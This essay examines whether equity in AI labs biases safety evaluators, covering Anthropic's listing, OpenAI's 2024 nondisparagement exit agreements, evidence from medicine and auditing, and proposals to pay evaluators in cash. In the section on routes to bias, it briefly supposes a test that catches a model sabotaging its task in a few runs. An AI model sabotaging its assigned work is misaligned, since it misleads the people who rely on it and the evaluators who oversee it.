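# Equity in AI labs as a conflict of interest for safety researchers, funders and advocates

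## How owning part of an AI company could sway a safety judgment

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They employ safety staff to study, assess or reduce the risks of those models, and they pay their staff partly in equity, which is an ownership stake in the company or a right to one. Some people outside the labs who fund safety research or campaign about AI also own equity in a lab, or expect donations from people who do. Equity usually loses value if the lab delays or abandons a model, so many of the people others rely on to call a model unsafe stand to lose money by doing so.

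Scholl, in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), complained that nearly all AI company staff get a substantial part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That understandably looks bad, but it is hard to show that a stake changed any particular decision, and most of the argument is about how worried to be without such proof.

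### How labs pay in equity

Shares are the simplest form of equity. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it pays off if the company grows. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they meet a condition, usually staying in the job for a certain time.

Promised equity vests when it becomes the employee's own. In the technology industry, this commonly happens over about four years. If a grant of 4,000 shares vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after two keeps 2,000 shares and loses the rest. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave, though OpenAI's exit terms once put that in doubt.

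Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no public market for them. Labs address this with tender offers, which are organised sales in which holders may sell some of their equity. In February 2026, TechBriefly (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had opened a tender offer for current and former employees, worth $5 billion to $6 billion, at a company valuation of about $350 billion. According to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, employees offered fewer shares than the programme could buy. Many of them passed up a chance to reduce their exposure to the company's fortunes, perhaps because of optimism, taxes or inertia.

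Anthropic's shares then began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offering price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). A listing gives the stake a public price and eventually lets staff sell without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Lock-up agreements delay this by barring insiders from selling for a set period. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. The remaining lock-up releases continue through the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

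Securities law generally bars employees from trading on knowledge of a serious undisclosed safety problem, so the people with the most to warn about may also be the least free to sell their shares before speaking up. Anthropic has considered making all employees sell on preset schedules, a practice more typical of top executives, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*, which cites The Information. Such schedules would address suspicions of insider trading, but employees would still have a financial stake in the shares they hadn't yet sold.

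EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes its award counts from the company's prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 a share, they come to $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

The $43.9 million average is a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher holds, though. The prospectus has no breakdown by employee, early hires hold far more than recent ones, and the figure ignores taxes and the average cost of about $2.91 to exercise an option. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited an outside estimate that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper and up to 2,800 passed $10 million. That distribution is a guess based on a model, but it's probably more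 informative than the average.

According to the EconoTimes figures, the restricted stock units were worth about $85 billion at the offering price, more than a third of the pool. They had not yet met their service condition when the company listed, and an employee who quits or loses the job before they vest can expect to forfeit them.

### A conflict of interest is a situation

Medicine has had to think about conflicts of interest for longer than AI has. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols for clinical trials, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. In the guide's words, the concept "implies a risk of influence and is not indicative of actual wrongdoing". *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for reporting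 trials, uses the same definition, and both list stock and options among the financial ties that researchers should declare.

When someone evaluates an AI lab's model, the primary interest is judging correctly whether the model is safe to train or release. The secondary interest is the value of the evaluator's shares in the lab. An evaluator with a large stake has a conflict of interest even if all their judgments are correct, and evaluators can be wrong without owning any shares.

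Anthropic's own governance rests partly on the idea that a financial stake can affect judgment. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public listing, the company wrote that it intends its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect a majority of the board, to consist of "financially disinterested trustees".

### Four routes from a stake to an outcome

Owning equity can bias evaluators without their noticing. Suppose a test catches a model sabotaging its task in 3 runs out of 100. Something may be wrong with the model, or the test may have been so artificial that the result means little. Both readings are reasonable. An evaluator who would be richer if the test were at fault may look a little harder for flaws in it, and stop looking a little sooner after finding one. They would sincerely deny that money influenced them. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical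 Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that industry ties have a measurable influence even on researchers who trust their own integrity. It gives the example of doctors, who assume that small gifts don't affect their behaviour, although they do.

People usually imagine deliberate self-interest, where an evaluator believes a model is dangerous but reports otherwise to protect the value of their shares. Such misreporting for financial gain surely happens in some professions. Nobody knows how often it happens among safety staff, and critics of lab equity don't need to assume that it happens at all.

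Fear of losing equity can keep employees silent without changing their judgment. An employee might conclude that the lab is breaking its own safety rules but keep quiet to protect their unvested equity. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists several reasons why lab employees might not report such violations: the wish to keep high pay, a workplace "code of silence", and the belief that reporting wouldn't change anything. Only the first has much to do with equity, so removing equity would leave the other reasons to stay silent.

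Selection can shift a lab's collective judgment without changing anyone's mind, because people who think the work is too dangerous decline the job or resign, while those who think it is fine, or who mainly want the money, join and stay. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that the wealth from a listing would attract people who put money over mission, and described candidates paying more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through the hiring process. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, according to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The company replied that it remains true to its vision. A firm that grows from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 people would have trouble keeping its culture at any level of pay, so this is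 weak evidence about equity in particular.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

For someone who does weigh up the money, a simple formula gives the size of the temptation:

expected cost of a warning = stake × fractional fall in value × chance that the warning changes the decision

The cases below are hypothetical. The first pair uses a $4 million stake, and the second uses the misleading Anthropic average of $43.9 million.

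| Hypothetical case | Stake | Fall in value | Chance that the warning is decisive | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that might delay a model | $4 million | 5% | 10% | $20,000 |
| Warning sure to stop the company | $4 million | 80% | 100% | $3.2 million |
| Warning that might delay a model | $43.9 million | 5% | 10% | about $220,000 |
| Warning sure to stop the company | $43.9 million | 80% | 100% | about $35 million |

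A cost of $20,000 is small for someone with $4 million in shares, whose value often moves by more than that. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day, according to Cameron, and at $88.30 on its second, according to MarketWatch. That 9% fall would have taken about $365,000 off a $4 million stake. Most of what safety staff do is routine, and for routine warnings the formula suggests that equity shouldn't matter much to someone who does the sums.

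The warning that would stop the company costs 160 times as much. Such a warning is rare, but it is the judgment the public most needs from safety staff. The cost also rises with seniority, because a junior evaluator may have a 10% chance of being decisive, while a chief executive who can order the delay has close to a 100% chance. Fore put each Anthropic founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, so a 5% fall would cost each of them around $1 billion on paper, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

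Labs do sometimes delay training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had held up the training of a new model to improve its protection against theft. Eleven days after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These may be the same delay. So caution is possible even when the stakes are huge. But a six-week delay is a low-cost form of caution, near the top of the table, and is weak evidence of how the same people would act if the right answer were to stop.

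The formula leaves out salary, which an employee loses along with the job, and friendships and status, which can matter more than salary or equity. It also leaves out the unvested equity an employee could lose through retaliation. In another hypothetical case, an employee with $2 million unvested and a 20% chance of being dismissed for speaking up faces an expected loss of $400,000, even if the warning changes nothing and the share price never moves. This loss is probably more relevant than the formula's result when employees stay silent out of fear.

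Some omissions reduce the conflict of interest, including the holder's own safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and shareholders face those risks too. Suppose an evaluator values their own life at $10 million and thinks that heeding their warning would cut their risk of death by one percentage point. If the warning has a 10% chance of being decisive, it is worth $10,000 to them. That offsets half of the $20,000 cost in the first case, even if they care about no one else.

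A warning could also increase the value of the holder's stake. A model that causes a disaster could ruin the company that sold it, so a shareholder has good reason to want someone to catch the problem first. But this incentive is limited, because a shareholder can't lose more than the whole stake, however much damage the model does to other people, and someone who sells before the damage appears loses nothing.

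### Evidence from medicine and auditing

The formula describes someone who calculates deliberately, so it doesn't cover unconscious bias. The best evidence on unconscious bias comes from other professions.

Drug trials offer the closest thing to a large real-world record of how financial ties relate to research findings. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge, Abraham and colleagues (2017) examined a random sample of 190 papers, describing 195 studies, from drug trials published in core clinical journals in 2013. The drug came out ahead in 78% of studies whose lead investigators had financial ties to the drug industry (103 of 132), compared with 52% of those without such ties (33 of 63). The gap remained after Ahn and colleagues adjusted for the source of funding, with the odds of a positive result about 3.6 times as high where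 there were ties (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). That adjustment matters because company-funded trials tend to favour new treatments, as Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) note in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*.

The difference is large, but it is only a correlation. Companies may seek out the investigators who work on the most promising drugs, in which case the ties follow the good results. Only about 10% of the investigators reported owning stock; consulting fees were far more common. For AI, the study supports a fairly modest claim, that judgments correlate with financial ties even in a field with control groups and statistical tests. The factor of 3.6 shouldn't be applied to other fields. Safety evaluation has much looser rules about what counts as a bad result, which leaves more room for bias.

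Experiments on auditors provide better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned the roles. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) described an experiment in which participants read identical information about a fictional company for sale, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. They then privately estimated the company's true value, with a reward for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. They apparently believed their higher estimates, since inflating them at that point could only cost them money.

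The same article reports a test of 139 working auditors from one of the big accounting firms. Each judged five ambiguous cases, and half the auditors imagined that the company they were auditing had hired them. That half was on average 30% more likely than the other half to find that the accounts complied with the rules.

These experiments were role-plays, and a real auditor also has a reputation and possible lawsuits to think about. But the tendency of skilled people to read unclear evidence in favour of the side that pays carries over to AI. Participants showed this bias after only imagining a client, without owning any equity. A safety evaluator paid entirely in cash still works for the lab, and the auditor results suggest that some of the bias would remain.

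Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether lab equity changes safety judgments. Such a study wouldn't be hard to design, but the labs would have to let their staff take part. Researchers could give the same ambiguous test results to evaluators with large, small and no equity stakes, hide from half the evaluators which lab built the model, and compare the verdicts.

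## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published documents showing that OpenAI had been telling departing employees they could lose vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Such threats are easier to document than bias in how someone reads a test result, because they usually leave paperwork while the bias leaves almost no trace.

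### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which were rights to a share of its future profits. New employees signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their vested units. Hardly anyone seems to have given this requirement much thought. Companies routinely ask for general releases, in which employees normally give up the right to sue over things that happened during the job.

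OpenAI's release went much further by including a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced some of the contract's wording, which made signatories liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. On paper, the damages from a critical blog post could exceed everything a former employee owned.

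The secrecy term probably did as much harm as the ban on criticism. Former employees couldn't warn new recruits about the contract or discuss it with each other, and outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no serious complaints.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide. In two cases covered by Piper's second report, for Vox, the exit documents expired after seven days, even though the joining papers allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book". A week is roughly the minimum that California law allows for considering a separation agreement, so the deadline may have been standard. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, one of four employment law experts whom Vox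 consulted, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

One departing employee refused to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity units and told him that, unless he signed, he couldn't take part in future tender offers. This would have left him with equity he had no practical way to sell. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it sole discretion over who could sell. They also let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

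### What happened in May 2024

Piper published her first report on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

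The next day, chief executive Sam Altman apologised on X. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

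Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, since the company never needs to cancel any if nearly everyone signs the release. The second report, published on 22 May with the leaked documents, makes his claim of ignorance much harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter stating that departing employees had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the clawback terms.

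Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew what was in the document, since chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely. But the terms were unusual enough that somebody senior must have chosen them. Vox asked OpenAI how the terms could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company didn't answer directly. Piper also published exit paperwork dated 29 April 2024, around or after the time Kwon's team had supposedly spotted the problem.

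Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff about the agreements on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped the nondisparagement terms from its exit papers and released most former staff from them, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

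A provision was mutual if OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper later wrote, in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that the exception for mutual provisions covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. So the people running one of OpenAI's main competitors may still be bound by contract not to criticise OpenAI.

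It was unclear at first how widely OpenAI had released people. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. Piper's reply gave fairly convincing evidence that the release was broader. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the announcement all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. Another former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, said the company had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on revealing that the agreement existed, so he had to ask for permission to tell anyone about his release.

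The May announcement did not change OpenAI's control over sales of equity. The company addressed most of this in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI promised everyone the same limit, stopped excluding people who had joined competitors, and gave up a claimed right to force holders to sell at "fair market value". It still gave current employees preference when sellers outnumbered buyers. Under that preference, current employees could count on selling up to $10 million each in that December's $1.6 billion sale to SoftBank, but former employees could count on only $2 million, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (2024). This is a mild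 penalty for leaving, and it applies whether or not a former employee criticises the company.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. According to his later public statement, the paperwork and his communications with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he didn't sign the release. He refused to sign because he and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI was worth more than the equity.

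TIME put Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. In a LessWrong reply to simeon_c, a user who wanted funders to compensate Kokotajlo, he wrote that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with roughly $350,000 or less.

He seems to have kept the units in the end, since OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who hadn't signed. But he couldn't have known that when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that he was willing to give them up. Refusing preserved his right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but he still couldn't publish its secrets, because he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

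### Why an unenforceable threat can still work

OpenAI might well have lost if it had tried to enforce the exit agreements in court. A contract normally needs an exchange, and OpenAI offered employees only the equity units they had already earned in return for a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The joining papers had also mentioned a "general release", which most people would take to mean a promise not to sue. Including a ban on criticism in that release looks like adding a new term after the deal is done. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads research at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, signed the release. She commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she understood from later legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

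OpenAI's best reply would have been that the units carried the condition from the start, so nobody had fully earned them until they signed. The joining papers might also have defined "general release" unusually broadly. Mutual agreements would have been easier to defend because each side gave something up, so the agreements OpenAI left in force in May 2024 were probably among the most likely to survive a legal challenge.

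An employee with a week to decide can't wait for a court to settle any of this. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in units and thinks there is only a 5% chance of losing them all for criticising OpenAI. Their expected loss is $100,000, before legal fees, and most of the benefit of speaking up goes to other people. The secrecy term would also have made it harder for employees to find out that the threat was weak, because they couldn't discuss the contract with former colleagues.

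People disagree about how much the agreements constrained those who signed them. The LessWrong post listed former OpenAI staff who had gone on to evaluate AI models or work on AI policy, and argued that the public could hardly trust people in such jobs if they had secretly promised not to criticise a leading lab. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, thought this overstated. He replied that people in those jobs rarely criticise individual companies in public anyway, that some signatories may never have noticed the clause, and that the post read the contract too broadly. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and had himself been under one of the agreements until recently. He is probably right that many signatories never felt gagged. But the public had no way of knowing which ones did, and not knowing which evaluators to trust made their work much less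 useful.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used nondisparagement agreements too. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised the matter in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum. McCandlish wrote that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

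McCandlish described the secrecy around the old agreements as a lack of clarity. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, replied that his agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence. Anthropic had since released him.

Someone who turned down Anthropic's agreement lost only a severance payment they had not yet received, and kept everything they had earned. That puts far less pressure on a person than OpenAI's threat to most of their family's wealth. Anthropic's agreements were also more likely to hold up in court, because the employee got something new in return for the promise.

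### The push for legal protection

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, to stop using vested equity to punish critics, and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

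Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to that last request because he thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that product teams would respond by keeping them out of sensitive meetings. This is a serious drawback, since safety staff can't warn anyone about what happens in meetings they don't attend. But it doesn't count against the request about equity, because a company can protect its secrets without restricting the opinions its former employees express.

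In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations. The rules don't cover every safety concern, because a lab can build a dangerous model without misleading investors.

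The exit agreements came up again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its non-profit parent should keep control of the business. In an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements (Fortune, 2025). Markov's statement deserves some weight because he is a former insider and made it formally to a court, but he was working at Anthropic by then, which gave him a possible conflict of interest.

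California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier labs from using contracts or retaliation to prevent certain employees from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

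The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors and former employees, and people couldn't sign away its protections. It too would mainly protect reports made to the government or within the company, so neither measure would do much for someone in Kokotajlo's position who wanted to say publicly that their former employer was reckless.

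### After the gag came off

OpenAI released its former staff from the contract, but most of them still held their equity. Some spoke up, in the open letter and the court brief, but few even mentioned publicly that OpenAI had released them. Hilton's first explanation was that their legal position was still somewhat unclear and the company had other ways to retaliate. He added that some were taking their time to decide what to say, and that most didn't want to attack a former employer or get involved in a controversy.

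Barnes wrote that, as far as she could recall, the financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, lab employees and other researchers held back mainly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for them or their colleagues, and a wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. People aren't always good judges of their own motives, and Barnes had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023, so she had less to lose than most. Still, a complete ban on nondisparagement agreements would leave all the reasons she listed in place.

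Equity doesn't keep everyone quiet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios. But a former employee whose stake had made them a little too optimistic about OpenAI would also have stayed quiet after May 2024, because they would have had nothing they wanted to say, even though they felt free to speak.

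## Whether safety staff should hold equity in their employer

A lab can drop every nondisparagement agreement and still pay its safety staff in shares. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl proposed that labs pay the people who judge a model's risks in cash instead, so that nobody whose job is to warn about those risks would lose a fortune by doing it. He thought this was far more basic than the elaborate safety schemes people used to debate, and that labs were failing to do it anyway.

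### Objections to cash pay

One objection in the comments was that labs pay in equity because they are short of cash. A commenter said mid-level staff at the large labs earned about $800,000 to $900,000 a year, roughly two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost about $600 million more a year. Others replied that a successful lab could raise the money by selling equity to investors, and that Scholl only wanted to change the pay of the few people who work on evaluations. By the same figures, paying 50 evaluators entirely in cash would cost about $28 million more a year. Cost is now a very poor excuse for Anthropic, at least, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash on hand at $131 billion.

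Equal pay is harder to define. Suppose that in February 2026, when Anthropic was valued at about $350 billion, one researcher got $600,000 in shares and a risk evaluator got $600,000 in cash. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gave $1.5 trillion as the expected valuation at listing. At that valuation, the researcher's shares would be worth about $2.6 million, ignoring dilution. The evaluator might reasonably feel cheated, and good candidates would prefer the researcher's job. The lab could promise to make up the difference later, but then the evaluator's pay would again depend on the share price. And now that anyone can buy Anthropic's stock, the lab would also have to stop evaluators from buying it with their cash.

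Paying safety staff in cash instead of equity could also discourage other staff from moving into safety roles. A researcher who switched from building models to evaluating them would have to exchange unvested shares for cash and sell vested ones, perhaps at a bad time. Labs could reduce this problem by converting unvested grants at the current share price, but researchers who expect the price to rise sharply would still dislike the exchange.

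A rule on evaluators' equity has to define who counts as an evaluator. As one commenter pointed out, a lab should already know who makes its release decisions, but these people are usually executives, who own far more equity than the evaluators who run the tests. A rule limited to evaluators would therefore leave the largest conflicts of interest in place. It would still do some good, because an executive who is keen to release a model will find it harder to do so if an evaluator with no shares has written that the model is dangerous.

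### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

If a lab doesn't offer cash in place of shares, employees have to decide whether to take the shares. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced on LessWrong that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. He wrote that the technology Anthropic was building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that the company might one day have to drop out of the AI race on its own.

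Carlsmith raised the equity problem himself. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. Scholl asked in the comments why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl considered turning it down one of the most basic precautions for someone whose evaluation might suggest that further training was unsafe.

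In his reply, Carlsmith conceded that choosing safety could cost shareholders a great deal, especially if it meant leaving the race, and that refusing equity would go far towards solving the problem. He added that equity could do harm through self-interest as well as biased beliefs.

He weighed this against the money, some of which he might give away. He guessed that many people sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, should be glad that various Anthropic employees hadn't refused equity, although he said this depended on how much they donated and to what. He also acknowledged wanting some of the money for himself, for security and freedom, to fund his own projects, and to help him support his family and perhaps raise children.

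The charity argument has merit. If a safety researcher turns down shares, nobody else donates them, so the choice is between perhaps millions of dollars for charity and somewhat more trustworthy judgment from one person. The donation may well be worth more when the researcher is junior and their opinion rarely decides anything, but probably not when they could stop a release. Carlsmith's personal reasons are normal, but they don't weaken Scholl's point, because they are the private interests that create the conflict.

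Carlsmith was also unsure what norm he would want. A lab could pay nobody in equity, pay only its safety staff the same total in cash, or pay safety staff less than their colleagues. Critics could also press safety staff to turn down equity with nothing in return. He worried that lower pay would steer researchers who care about both safety and money towards making models more capable. This is a strong argument against a pay cut, but it doesn't apply if safety staff get equal pay in cash. However, Carlsmith didn't set Anthropic's pay policy, and declining the equity would have meant a large pay cut for him.

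He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up if his role or his view changed. But he would be making that later decision as a shareholder, possibly one with plans for the money. It would help to write down in advance what would make him sell, such as gaining a say in whether Anthropic releases a model.

### "It doesn't affect me"

An Anthropic employee with equity was much less worried. They wrote that the equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they couldn't remember thinking about it when they argued internally for something commercially costly. If the value of their shares drove them, they said, they would put more effort into tax planning. They thought their friends, their stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know biased them far more, and that a choice like living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times the effect.

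Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a real risk and said that outsiders were entitled not to believe them. The employee might still be right, but someone with an unconscious bias would give the same account as someone with none, so the account is weak evidence either way. The point about taxes is decent evidence against deliberate greed, but almost no evidence of how someone reads an ambiguous test result.

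The claim about friends is more convincing, and it fits what Beth Barnes said about her time at OpenAI. The claim suggests that cash pay would remove only a small part of the bias. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, that safety staff should turn down equity and also plan how to resist the views of the people around them. Scholl agreed that the other biases were worth avoiding too. It makes sense to change how staff are paid, even if pay matters less than friends, because a lab can change its contracts much more easily than its employees can change their friends.

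The discussion also produced an argument in favour of equity. A researcher with equity who wants to delay a model can tell colleagues that the delay is right even though it will cost them all money. That could be more persuasive than the same request from someone without equity. It probably works only inside the company, because outsiders struggle to tell which statements are against a lab's interests, and many already think labs talk about human extinction because it's good for business.

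### What employees have done

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence than what people say about their own motives. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity.

So the prospect of vesting doesn't stop everyone from leaving. But Coxon still had his OpenAI equity, and may have needed Anthropic's money less than a colleague in their first job would. Nobody knows how many people with similar worries stayed for the extra two months, or for four years. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Comparing the dates of such resignations with vesting dates would be useful, because a cluster just after large grants vested would suggest that equity had delayed some of them.

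In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Many of them presumably held equity, yet they asked for something that might slow their employers down.

The signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a slowdown across the whole industry need not hurt any one company's shares. No lab would lose its place to a rival, and all of them could spend less on competing. The leaders might gain if the rules made it harder for new companies to catch up. Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices on its own, but wants the rest of the pacing agenda to apply across the industry. Each signature was also one of more than 1,100, so it had little chance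 of being decisive, and under the cost formula that makes the cost to the signer low. A petition asking the signers' own lab to stop while its competitors carried on would be much stronger evidence.

Political donations at least involve spending money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate, and groups backing him. Bores supported states' right to regulate AI safety, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed him. These employees were clearly willing to defy a boss. But the biggest donors are a small and probably wealthy group, and state safety rules that bind every lab might have little effect on OpenAI's value. At Anthropic, staff donations matched the chief executive's politics, which could reflect shared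 beliefs, shared interests or both.

Their conduct is good evidence against the view that equity simply makes staff obey their employer. It is much weaker evidence about whether equity leads staff to find a borderline test result slightly more reassuring, because none of these people had to give a verdict on a particular model with their own shares at stake.

### Selling, declining and pledging

An employee whose lab won't offer cash in place of equity can decline the equity, sell it, or promise it to charity. Declining removes the stake entirely, but the employee gives up most of their pay if the two-thirds figure is right. Selling lets the employee keep the proceeds, but only vested shares can be sold, and Anthropic's lock-up prevents staff from selling everything at once.

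Anthropic encourages pledging by matching the equity that employees donate. According to an employee in the discussion with Carlsmith, relatively early staff get a 3:1 match on up to 50% of their equity, and later staff get a 1:1 match on up to 25%. The table applies these terms to a hypothetical $4 million stake, assuming that Anthropic pays its match in shares and that no shares have been sold yet.

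| Choice | Private stake | Stake for charity | Total riding on the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Pledge 25% with a 1:1 match | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Pledge 50% with a 3:1 match | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Sell everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |

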